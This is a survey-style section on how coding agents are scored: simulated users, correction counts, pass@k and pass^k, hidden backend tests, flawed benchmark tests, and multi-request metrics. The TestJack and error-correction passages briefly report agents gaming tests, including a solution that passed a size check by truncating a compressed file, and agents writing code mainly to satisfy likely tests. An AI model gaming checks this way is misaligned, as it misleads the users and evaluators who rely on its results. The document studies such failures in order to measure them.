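Real developers behave differently from some of the simulated ones. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users pushed back in nearly half of turns, while agents asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. In ColBench's backend tasks, the simulated user waits for the agent to ask questions, so these tasks test a behavior that was rare in the real sessions. SWE-Together and Asuka-Bench are closer to the real sessions because their simulated users object to work the agent has already done.

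The most direct comparison of outcomes with human and simulated users comes from customer service. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) used 483 conversations in which people brought airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench to an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 61% of these conversations. With simulated users who had the task description but no particular personality, the success rate differed by 9 percentage points when GPT-5.4 Mini played the user, and by 21 points when Llama 3.1 8B or Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did.

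Making the user more lifelike often made the results less accurate. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customers, those with personas written by the PPol method were the hardest for a model judge to tell from people, but the error in the success rate grew from 9 to 22 points. Kantharuban and Mueller explain that a persona can change how cooperative the user is or how hard the task becomes. Their method, CUE, learns how people behave from real conversations and turns this into instructions for the simulated user. It cut the error to 12 points with Gemini, but with Llama it did worse than using no persona.

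They also measured how much real people differ from one another, which gives a fairer standard than perfect agreement. When two people wrote a document with an AI assistant for the same task, the quality of their documents differed by an average of 0.85 to 1.48 points on a ten-point scale. The documents from simulated users differed by at least 2.21 points from those of the people they imitated, although ratings of the conversations mostly fell within the human range.

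Such problems are hard to find with the usual quality checks. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., 2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users and tested whether four existing sets of measures would give the faulty users lower scores. The set adapted from SWE-Together detected six of the ten, but none of the four sets detected a user that favored one agent over the others. Asuka-Bench could have this problem because GPT-5.4 writes the user's feedback and is also one of the agents tested. Nothing in the results shows that GPT-5.4 favored itself, but the usual checks probably wouldn't detect it if it did.

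Zhou and colleagues' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had chosen both the faults and the measures. They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that behaved most like the real users did not reproduce the ranking of agents best.

For coding, there is encouraging but limited evidence that simulated users produce model rankings similar to those from real users. Kim and colleagues compared their ranking of five models with Agent Arena's, which is based on real users' sessions. The two rankings disagreed on one of the ten pairs of models, while SWE-Together's published ranking disagreed with Agent Arena's on two. With so few models, the two simulators' agreement with Agent Arena differs by only one pair.

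The argument for simulated users is largely that they cost less than real users and make studies easier to repeat. A developer who has worked through a task with one agent will remember it when trying the next, but a simulated user can start over each time. Dialogue-SWEBench fixes the opening message and uses a model with public weights, so other researchers can run the same user years later. FronTalk's drawings show that a weak simulated user can also improve when a better model becomes available.

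Simulation can be useful to individual developers too. Kim and colleagues had 16 people replay parts of their own sessions with three unnamed agents, and 14 ranked the agents differently than they had predicted. The participants thought 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them and another 38% partly did.

On this evidence, simulated users are good enough for testing how agents handle questions, complaints and changes of plan. But a 60% success rate with a simulated user doesn't imply that real users would succeed 60% of the time.

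### Corrections as a second score

Two agents can produce equally good code and still demand very different amounts of effort from the user. SWE-Together therefore reports a score called User Correction alongside success. A model labels each message from the simulated user. A message that says the work is wrong, incomplete or off track is a correction and counts as 1. A message that only hints at a problem is a nudge and counts as 0.2. New requests, neutral questions and approvals count as nothing:

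$$C=N_{\text{correction}}+0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}$$

If the owner of the guest house points out that the weekend rate is missing, asks whether the agent is sure about the long-stay discount, and then requests a tourist tax, the User Correction score is 1.2. Lower scores are better. The average over all tasks ranged from 1.38 for Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest success rate, to 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7, which had the lowest. Across the seven models, the correlation between User Correction and success rate was −0.92.

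Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less steering. Some of that correlation is built in, because an agent that misses a requirement scores lower and also gives the user something to correct. The number of corrections is most useful for comparing agents with similar success rates. GLM-5.2, for example, succeeded slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (55% against 58%) but needed slightly fewer corrections (1.53 against 1.59). If the simulated user tends to stay silent when an agent does something unexpected, as Kim and colleagues found, the count may be low because it leaves out problems that a real developer would have raised.

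Kim and colleagues combine success and effort in one number. If $s$ is the percentage of goals the agent met, and $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and the simulated user sent after the opening request, the score is

$$B=s\cdot\frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}.$$

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met almost the same share of goals (65.3% and 65.1%), but Opus needed slightly fewer messages and scored 81.6 to Sonnet's 78.0. The formula counts every message equally, including approvals and new requests, and scores can exceed 100. If the real owner sent three messages, an agent scores 100 by meeting every goal after three messages from the simulated owner, or by meeting half the goals after one. Most customers would not consider those two results equally good, which is a reason to report success and effort separately, as SWE-Together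 does.

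## Success rates from hidden tests of backend code

ColBench's two backend scores also work for benchmarks in which the number of hidden tests varies from task to task. If task $i$ has $m_i$ tests and the agent's program passes $t_i$ of them, the fraction of tests passed and the success rate over $N$ tasks are

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{t_i}{m_i},\qquad S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[t_i=m_i],$$

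where $\mathbf{1}[t_i=m_i]$ is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two agents each do three jobs for the guest house. The table shows how many tests their programs pass.

| | Price function (10 tests) | Discount codes (10 tests) | Booking service (40 tests) | Fraction of tests passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 4 | 70% | 67% |
| Agent B | 9 | 8 | 36 | 87% | 0% |

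Agent A has the higher success rate, but Agent B passes more of the tests. The success rate is the better guide for someone who can't repair code, because two of Agent A's programs are usable straight away, while all three of Agent B's have a fault. A programmer might still prefer to take over Agent B's work, because Agent A built very little of the booking service.

Pooling all 60 tests gives different figures again, 40% for Agent A and 88% for Agent B. Pooling lowers Agent A's figure by 30 points because two thirds of the tests are for the booking service. A "tests passed" figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether each task or each test has equal weight.

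Such reversals also happen in practice. When Zhou and colleagues compared ways of training Llama-3.1-8B on ColBench, Multi-Turn DPO, which has no critic, passed 48.0% of tests and succeeded on 34.4% of tasks. A variant of SWEET-RL, whose critic produced a single number instead of word probabilities, passed 45.3% of tests but succeeded on 36.2% of tasks. Neither difference is large, but the two scores rank the methods in opposite order. The variant passed fewer tests overall because it passed about 14% of tests on the tasks it failed, compared with 21% for Multi-Turn DPO.

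### Why tests of one task fail together

The model trained with the full SWEET-RL method passed 56.8% of ColBench's tests. If each test passed independently at that rate, a function would pass all ten with probability $0.568^{10}\approx 0.0035$, or three or four tasks in 1,000. The model succeeded on 404 of 1,000 tasks.

This is partly because some tasks are easier than others, and partly because the tests for a task all run the same code, so one mistake can make many or even all of them fail. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, the test suite didn't compile in 236 (18.1%) of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests for new features, most often because the agent's code lacked a name that the tests used or had the wrong data types.

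The beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own probability of passing a test, reproduces both ColBench figures if the correlation between two tests of the same task is about 0.76. With a correlation $\rho$, $m$ tests carry as much information about an agent's average pass rate as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests, which for ColBench's ten comes to about 1.3. Adding tests to existing tasks therefore does little to make the average more precise, while adding tasks does a lot. Extra tests have a different use. They can catch faults that the first ones missed, and for the same programs they can only lower the success rate or leave it unchanged.

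### Several attempts at one task

An agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, because language models choose their words partly at random. Many benchmarks therefore run each task several times. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is pass^k (read "pass hat k"). If an agent made $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

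$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts all possible groups of $k$ attempts. The numerator counts the groups in which every attempt failed for pass@k, and those in which every attempt succeeded for pass^k. Suppose an agent tries the price function four times and succeeds twice. Of the six possible pairs of attempts, one contains two failures and one contains two successes. For $k=2$, pass@k is therefore $1-1/6=5/6\approx0.83$ and pass^k is $1/6\approx0.17$.

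The correct estimators of pass@k and pass^k need at least $k$ attempts at every task. Calculating them directly from the observed success rate of 0.5 gives $1-0.5^2=0.75$ for pass@2 and $0.5^2=0.25$ for pass^2, but this shortcut is biased. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* showed that it underestimates pass@k on average, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that it also overestimates pass^k. The shortcut in effect draws attempts with replacement, so it can draw the same attempt twice, and both draws then have the same result.

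The order of averaging also affects pass@2 and pass^2. Suppose an agent always solves one task and never solves another. With two attempts at each, both metrics average 50% across the tasks. Applying the formulas to the overall success rate of 50% would instead give 75% and 25%, the correct values for an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore computes the estimate for each task before averaging.

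Pass@k measures whether a few tries are enough to get one working program, which is useful to a developer who can tell which program works. The owner of the guest house can't see the hidden tests, so four candidate price functions may be no more helpful than one. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer service agents, introduced pass^k to measure whether an agent handles the same problem correctly every time. This matters to a company whose customers often make the same request. For someone who asks once and uses whatever comes back, pass@1 is the relevant measure, and it equals pass^1.

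Recent scores show that agents often fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 defensive security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@1 of 67.1% and a pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) of 79.2%. If every task had the same 67.1% chance of success on each attempt, pass@4 would have been 98.8%. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 64.7% in both the Codex and Hermes harnesses, averaged over three effort settings. It succeeded on all three attempts on 54.7% of tasks in Codex and 51.3% in Hermes, compared with the 27% expected if every task had the same chance of success. The two harnesses may therefore differ slightly in reliability despite having the same pass@1.

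The $k$ attempts must be separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows that the formula can give failed programs high scores if someone counts each test of a single program as an attempt. A failed program that passes four of its ten tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%.

### Testing a service that has to run

ColBench's tests call a Python function directly, but a complete backend service must be running before it can be tested. To test one, the benchmark first builds a container, an isolated package with the program and the libraries and settings it needs. It then starts the service and waits for it to accept connections. After that, a test program sends HTTP requests, the messages that browsers and apps send to servers, and inspects the responses.

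For the guest house, one test might request a booking for Friday and Saturday night and check that the response indicates success and gives a price of 240 euros. It might then fetch the booking to check that the service stored it, and try to read it while logged in as a different guest. The tests don't examine the source code, so the agent can organize the program in any way. But if a missing library stops the service from starting, it fails every test, however good the booking logic is.

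ABC-Bench uses hidden tests to score agents on 224 tasks in 8 programming languages and 19 frameworks. Yang and colleagues started from 2,000 open-source repositories. For each service, an agent running on GPT-5 wrote tests for some of the operations, got the service running, and removed the code behind those operations. The agent being tested has to write the missing code. In 92 of the tasks, it also has to create the files that install and start the service.

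Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the top score, a pass@1 of 63.2% averaged over three attempts at each task. Yang and colleagues split the 92 set-up tasks into two stages to see where agents failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the service running in about 78% of cases, and about 80% of those services then passed the functional tests. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got fewer than half of the services running, but over 80% of those passed.

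Yang and colleagues conclude that set-up and deployment are the main bottleneck. Their conclusion is convincing for these 92 tasks, but the other 132 come with a working environment. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5 made more logic errors than any other kind. The small model Qwen3-8B made 76 missing-file errors, compared with 19 for GPT-5.

The results by language also need careful reading, because the Rust scores must come from just four tasks, each attempted three times. Every Rust score in the paper is a multiple of one twelfth, and the scores for the other languages account for 220 of the 224 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and most other open models scored zero on Rust, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that models handle less common languages badly.

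### BackendForge and the effect of 640 extra tests

Each BackendForge task has a written specification and a formal description of the service's operations, which Guo and colleagues together call the visible contract. The 56 tasks have 2,345 operations and 7,890 tests in total, or about 141 tests per task. If a service needs a payment provider or a calendar, the benchmark supplies a simple imitation that always behaves the same way.

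Every test must be based on the contract. For example, if a client asks to delete a booking that doesn't exist, some services return an error, and others report success because the booking is gone either way. Both responses are reasonable, so if the contract doesn't specify one, a test that accepts only one adds a hidden requirement.

Guo and colleagues had one language-model agent write tests from the contract and another reject those that went beyond it, which produced 7,250 base tests. A third agent wrote a reference solution that had to pass them. The test-writing agent then looked for further tests that the reference solution failed. If the reviewing agent agreed that the contract supported such a test, the third agent repaired the solution and reran all the accepted tests. The reviewing agent rejected 113 proposals, and 640 new tests were added to the benchmark.

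Those 640 tests increased the total by less than 9% but changed the results greatly. The table shows how many of the 56 services passed every test before and after the new tests were added.

| Model | Base tests | Final tests | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 10 | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 16 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 2 | 91% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 | 1 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 3 | 75% |

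GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 55.4% to 28.6%, but it overtook Claude Opus 4.7, whose rate fell further. The final tests include the base tests, so the last column shows the share of services passing the base tests that broke some other documented rule. That share ranged from roughly half to nearly all.

About 30% of the added tests check who may see or change what, and another 20% check whether stored data stays consistent, compared with 14% and 2% of the base tests. The selection favored difficult cases, because a test was added only if a reference solution written by a language model failed it. The test-writing agent was also told to write tests likely to catch the bugs such models make. Testing rules picked at random from the contract would probably have caused a smaller drop in success rates. But a service that lets one guest cancel another guest's booking is faulty regardless of how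 the test was selected.

Guo and colleagues also let DeepSeek V4 Pro run the hidden tests while it worked. The feedback showed only whether the service had passed and, if not, whether it had failed during building, starting or testing. With this feedback, the model completed seven tasks instead of two. In one of the failures, it submitted a service that was still failing after nine checks, although it could have continued.

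The BackendForge scores date from July 2026 and the ABC-Bench scores from January. Both predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so neither set covers the newest models.

### Adding security tests

*BAXBENCH* (2025) checks backend code with both functional tests and attacks. Functional tests use ordinary inputs, so they would miss a booking search that returns the right results for every ordinary name but lets an attacker read everyone's bookings by typing a database command into the name field. Security experts wrote the attacks for the benchmark's 28 kinds of backend application, which make up 392 tasks across different frameworks.

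BaxBench reports pass@1, the share of programs that pass the functional tests, and sec_pass@1, the share that pass those tests and also resist every attack. The difference between the two is the share of programs that work but have a demonstrated security hole. A program that resists every attack could still have a hole that none of them targets, so sec_pass@1 is best read as an upper limit on the share that is both correct and secure. The original scores are from February 2025, too old to describe current models.

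### Safeguards against bad tests

A test that rejects correct code makes an agent look worse than it is. On the booking site, the owner might ask for the calendar to reject a departure date before the arrival date, and a test might require the exact message "Invalid dates." An agent whose code shows "Please check your dates" would fail. Weak tests make an agent look better than it is. If no test books a stay of seven nights or longer, a function without the long-stay discount passes.

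The simplest safeguard is to run the reference solution against its own tests. Llama-3.1-70B wrote ColBench's functions, descriptions and tests, and Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks in which the function passed its tests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excluded two problems from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, both well-known collections of short Python problems, because the reference solutions failed in its test setup.

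ABC-Bench also requires that tests pass on the original service and fail once the relevant code is removed. The second requirement eliminates tests that any program would pass, but a test that detects a missing function can still overlook a subtle mistake. Running the reference solution also can't reveal that a test is too strict, because the reference already contains any arbitrary detail the test requires.

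Finding overly strict tests requires comparing them with the stated requirements, as in BackendForge, or having people review them. Zhou and colleagues inspected ColBench's 1,000 backend test tasks by hand. Three experts reviewed every candidate for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but later audits show that they still missed some overly strict tests.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that the model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never names, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the original developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the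 tests check all three although the description covers only one. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 59.4% rate applies only to the reviewed tasks, which OpenAI chose because they were hard for its model.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the share of tasks with overly strict tests in the full benchmark. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models judged the tests too strict. On tasks whose tests were already known to be good or too strict, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. The 30 best agents on Verified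 solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks could have low success rates because they are hard. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests and reran 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% passed. If all of these are correct, some agents' success rates on Verified should be up to 12 points higher. But loosening can let wrong code through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed, so the true share of wrongly rejected solutions is probably below 61%.

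Aggarwal and Hu's criterion needs adjusting for a benchmark like ColBench, because a test may fairly require an omitted detail if the simulated user would reveal it when asked. The test is unfair if the user gives a wrong answer, or if no sensible question would get the user to reveal the detail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. A parallel review by agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the benchmark to be broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter didn't flag, so more tasks may be broken.

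The best model had nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. That leaves about 144 failures, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken. Some of these tasks are easier to pass because their tests are too weak. Others have a strict test that a model can pass by guessing or remembering the expected detail. In OpenAI's audit of Verified, GPT-5.2's reasoning on one task included a parameter that the hidden tests needed but the problem description didn't clearly require. The parameter came from the release notes of Django, a web framework, which were in the model's training data.

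### Tests that accept wrong code

SWE-bench Verified ran only the test files that the original developers had changed when they fixed the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on passing solutions from three tools and found that 7.2% to 8.4% were wrong, mostly because they had broken something else.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) used newly written tests, which can find errors that the developers' own tests miss. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing solutions, or about 20%. In a sample of 100 rejected solutions, 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete. In 53 of the 500 tasks, however, some of the new tests required details specific to the reference solution, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests. For one bug, the reference solution shortened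 displayed text to 42 characters, and the new tests rejected correct fixes that didn't do the same.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on GPT-5.5 compare each passing solution with the task description, look for requirements it might violate and write tests for them. A new test counted against the solution only if the reference solution passed it and a reviewing agent found that the description required the tested behavior. Of 4,487 passing solutions across five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one such test. In one task, the original tests compared the sizes of two compressed files, and one solution passed after cutting off part of a file to make it smaller, even though the file could no longer be decompressed.

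The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose designers had written new tests to avoid weak ones. DeepSWE supplied 63% of the solutions and 80% of the rejections, so the overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark. Language models made the final judgments, some of which may be wrong. Even so, the DeepSWE result is a reason for caution about ABC-Bench and BackendForge, which also rely on tests written for the benchmark.

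The two kinds of error push a success rate in opposite directions, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel out. If $R$ is the reported success rate, $a$ the share of passing programs that are wrong and $b$ the share of failing programs that are correct, the corrected rate is

$$R'=R(1-a)+(1-R)b.$$

Suppose two agents both score 60% on the hidden tests. Let $a$ be the share of an agent's passing solutions that are actually wrong, and $b$ the share of its failing solutions that are actually correct. A careful agent that often chooses a different design from the reference might have an $a$ of 10% and a $b$ of 20%, for a corrected success rate of 62%. An agent that writes code mainly to satisfy likely tests might have an $a$ of 30% and a $b$ of 5%, for a corrected rate of 44%. Averaging $a$ and $b$ over the whole benchmark would hide this difference, so an audit has to estimate them for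 each agent.

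## Scoring a sequence of requests on one codebase

An agent that keeps extending its own code can carry errors from one task into the next, which can't happen when the benchmark supplies the starting code for every task. For example, the agent might break a guest house's weekend rate while adding discount codes, then calculate the tourist tax correctly on the wrong price. A benchmark could reasonably count the tax request as a success because the tax calculation is correct, or as a failure because the resulting amount is wrong.

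The benchmark's designers have to decide which tests count. Suppose an agent adds a tax to a booking system and breaks the weekend rate from an earlier request. If the tests cover only the tax, they might use a Tuesday night booking and pass. A cumulative suite would fail because it also reruns the tests for the weekend rate.

Benchmark designers also have to decide what happens after an agent fails a request. If they end the run, the score measures how far the agent gets before its first failure. If they let the agent continue with the faulty code, the score can describe the finished software, including any repairs the agent made along the way. If they give the agent a correct codebase before every request, the score measures only how well it handles one request at a time.

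### Fail-stop scoring in EvoCode-Bench

EvoCode-Bench has 26 tasks with 227 requests in total. Its main score, MT@4, uses fail-stop scoring and gives the agent four attempts at each task. The tests are cumulative, and when a request overturns an earlier requirement, new checks replace the outdated ones. Let $r_{t,a,i}$ be 1 if attempt $a$ at task $t$ passes the tests after request $i$, and 0 if it fails them or has already ended. With $T$ tasks and $N_t$ requests in task $t$,

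$$\text{MT@4}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\max_{a\le 4} r_{t,a,i}.$$

An attempt gets no credit after its first failure, so the maximum always comes from the attempt that got through the most requests. Suppose four attempts at a five-request task complete 1, 2, 4 and 0 requests before failing. The task contributes 4/5 = 0.80 to MT@4, although the mean score across the attempts is 7/20 = 0.35. Like pass@4, MT@4 is a best-of-four score, and it overstates what a user would get from a single run.

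The benchmark also reports Comp, the share of tasks that at least one of the four attempts completes. The task in the example adds nothing to Comp because no attempt got past the fifth request.

For the third score, SR ("single-round"), the benchmark applies the reference solution for all earlier requests, so the agent starts from a correct codebase and gets one attempt at the next request. SR averages over all 227 requests, so a task with 15 requests has three times the weight of a task with five. In MT@4, both tasks count equally.

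| Agent | MT@4 | SR | Comp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest SR of the 13 agents but ranked third on MT@4. Shen and colleagues present this as a sign that skill at single requests doesn't guarantee reliability over a sequence. But Opus 4.6's lead over Opus 4.7 on SR is only five requests out of 227, which weakens the example. A more striking result is that SR is 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4 for 12 of the 13 agents, even though MT@4 allows four attempts and SR only one.

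### What the gap between the two scores means

An obvious explanation for the gap is that agents write code that is hard to build on. Shen and colleagues support this by comparing individual requests. Of 21,234 requests that failed in the multi-request runs, the same model could solve 57.0% when it started from a correct codebase. The share was 15.0% for first requests and above 80% for those after the twelfth.

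However, the agent never saw most of the requests counted as failures. A run can fail only once under fail-stop scoring, and the benchmark's logs contain 3,657 executions, so at least 17,577 of the 21,234 failures (83%) must be zeros for requests that came after the run had ended. If an agent fails the second of 15 requests, the remaining 13 also count as failures, though the agent might have handled many of them. This alone would make the share of solvable failures grow along the sequence, because unseen requests make up more and more of the total.

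The pass rates for successive requests raise a similar problem. Averaged over all agents, the best-of-four pass rate falls from 46.7% at the first request to 21.3% at the fifth, while SR stays between 52% and 57% from the third request to the eighth. A fail-stop pass rate can never rise, because failed attempts don't continue to later requests, so its fall isn't evidence that a growing codebase is harmful. The share of surviving cases that pass the next request is more informative. Dividing each published rate by the one before it gives 78% at the second request, 74% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 93% at the fifth. These shares don't prove that a growing codebase is harmless, because stronger agents and easier tasks make up more of the survivors as the sequence goes on.

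Even an agent that never gets worse will have a low fail-stop score if the sequence is long. If it passes each request with the same probability $p$, the average share of $N$ requests that it survives is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p^i.$$

With $p=0.9$, this comes to 74% of five requests, 59% of ten, 40% of twenty and 9% of a hundred. Fail-stop scores therefore aren't directly comparable between benchmarks with sequences of different lengths.

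The pass rate also depends on the kind of request. Over the first three requests of a task, agents passed 43.2% of the requests that only add something, 31.9% of those that correct earlier behavior, and 25.0% of those that overturn a basic assumption. In one task, the agent must first store one kind of checksum, a short code for detecting changes in a file, and later replace it with another. Agents often left traces of the old behavior. By the middle of the sequence, agents passed about 24% of each kind of request.

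### Tolerance scoring in EvoWeb

EvoCode-Bench also gives no credit for a nearly correct result. The commentary *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* points out that a single regression reduces the score for a whole request to zero, even if 98% of the test cases pass. Only a few customers would abandon a project over that. Nukrai and colleagues designed EvoWeb's scoring around this uncertainty about how much a user will tolerate.

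After each of the nine follow-up requests for an EvoWeb application, a browser agent runs five tests. Three cover the new feature, one checks that it works with an earlier feature, and one repeats a test from an earlier request. A test scores 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a partial pass and 0 for a failure. A request's accuracy, $a_r$, is the average score of its tests.

The scoring then imagines a user with a tolerance threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, who keeps making requests as long as every result so far has scored at least $t$. A user with a threshold of 0 never leaves, and one with a threshold of 1 leaves after the first imperfect result. Let $g_r(t)$ be 1 if the user gets as far as making request $r$, and 0 otherwise. The functionality delivered to this user over $R$ requests is

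$$Q(t)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}g_r(t)\,a_r,$$

and $S(t)$ is the number of consecutive requests, counted from the first, that score at least $t$. Nobody knows the right threshold, so Nukrai and colleagues average over all of them:

$$\text{Grade}=\int_0^1 Q(t)\,dt,\qquad \text{Survival}=\int_0^1 S(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose an agent's five results for the guest house score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.4. The table shows the outcomes for users with different thresholds.

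| Threshold | Requests made | $Q(t)$ | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 5 | 0.76 | 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 5 | 0.76 | 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.36 | 1 |

Weighting each row by the width of its range gives a Grade of $0.4\times0.76+0.2\times0.76+0.2\times0.48+0.2\times0.36=0.624$ and a Survival of 3.4 requests. A shortcut uses $m_r$, the lowest score among the first $r$ requests, with $m_0=1$. The Grade is the average of $a_r m_{r-1}$, and Survival is the sum of $m_r$ over all requests.

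Other rules give very different scores for the same run. If only a perfect result counts as a success, the agent succeeds on the first and fourth requests. Scoring each request independently then gives 0.40, while binary fail-stop scoring gives 0.20 because the run ends at the second request. The plain mean is 0.76. EvoWeb's strictest score, $Q(1)$, is 0.36 instead of 0.20 because the user still receives the second result, which scores 0.8, before leaving. EvoWeb's "fail-stop score" therefore gives more credit than the rule in EvoCode-Bench.

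The agent always gets all ten requests, and the benchmark applies the imagined user's thresholds to the recorded scores afterward. Researchers can therefore try any stopping rule without running the agent again, but the Grade still assumes that every threshold is equally common among users. It also penalizes early mistakes heavily. If nine results are perfect and one scores 0.5, the mean accuracy is 0.95 regardless of order, but the Grade is 0.95 when the 0.5 comes last and 0.50 when it comes first.

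| Model | Mean accuracy, $Q(0)$ | Grade | Strictest user, $Q(1)$ | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.897 | 0.694 | 0.208 | 7.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.854 | 0.684 | 0.164 | 7.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.848 | 0.622 | 0.133 | 6.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.859 | 0.608 | 0.132 | 6.50 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.774 | 0.503 | 0.173 | 5.42 |

Claude Fable 5 leads on every score, but its lead of 0.010 over Kimi K3 on Grade is within the variation between runs. Mean accuracy and Grade rank the 14 models similarly, with no model moving more than two places. The ranking changes more under the strictest threshold, $Q(1)$. Qwen3.8 ranks ninth on Grade but second on $Q(1)$, which means that its average work is mediocre but its first imperfect result tends to come relatively late.

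### Joining features is harder than adding them

Of EvoWeb's three kinds of test, agents scored lowest on those that connect new features with earlier ones. Nukrai and colleagues calculated separate Grades for eight models, and the averages were 0.580 for repeated tests of earlier features, 0.550 for tests of new features and 0.510 for tests that connect the two. The order was the same for all eight models.

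On the booking site, a connecting test might create a discount code on the owner's page and then check whether the code lowers the price in the booking form. An agent can build both pages correctly and still fail if they don't share data. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave each page its own copy of the records, so whatever one request added never reached later pages.

Each application has a hidden map of which features depend on which others. Among the last three requests, accuracy was lower for features that depended on more earlier features, and for those at the end of longer dependency chains. Comparing only the last three requests removes much of the effect of codebase size, but features with many dependencies may also be harder in other ways. The eight models scored an average of 0.04 lower on connections than on new features. This drop is fairly small, but it appears in every model, so it's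 unlikely to be due to chance.

### The forgetting rate in FronTalk

A final score can't distinguish a feature that the agent never built from one that it built and later broke. FronTalk's forgetting rate is meant to isolate the second problem. Let $p_k$ be the number of request $k$'s tests that the website passes immediately after that request, and $q_k$ the number of the same request's tests that the final website passes. Over $T$ requests, the forgetting rate is

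$$\text{FR}=1-\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}q_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}p_k}.$$

The forgetting rate leaves out the last request because no later request could break the work done for it. Suppose the owner makes four requests, and the first three have ten tests each. Right after the agent finishes each of those three, its website passes 9, 8 and 8 of that request's tests, or 25 in total. After the fourth request, the website passes 8, 6 and 6 of the same tests, or 20 in total. The forgetting rate is $1-20/25=20\%$.

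A weaker agent might pass only 2, 2 and 1 of the tests at first and still pass all five of those at the end. Its forgetting rate is zero because so few passing tests could later fail, but its website is far worse. Wu and colleagues found this pattern with written requests, where GLM-4.1V had a forgetting rate of 5.8% and passed 18.2% of all tests at the end, while GPT-4o had a forgetting rate of 21.4% and passed 56.0%. A low forgetting rate indicates a good agent only when the pass rate is also high, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a forgetting rate of 4.5% and passed 75.0%.

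The forgetting rate can also be negative. If the weaker agent repairs an old feature while working on the last request, its final website passes six of the tests instead of five, and the rate is $1-6/5=-20\%$. The formula subtracts repairs from losses, so a rate near zero could mean that nothing changed or that the agent broke several features and fixed about as many others.

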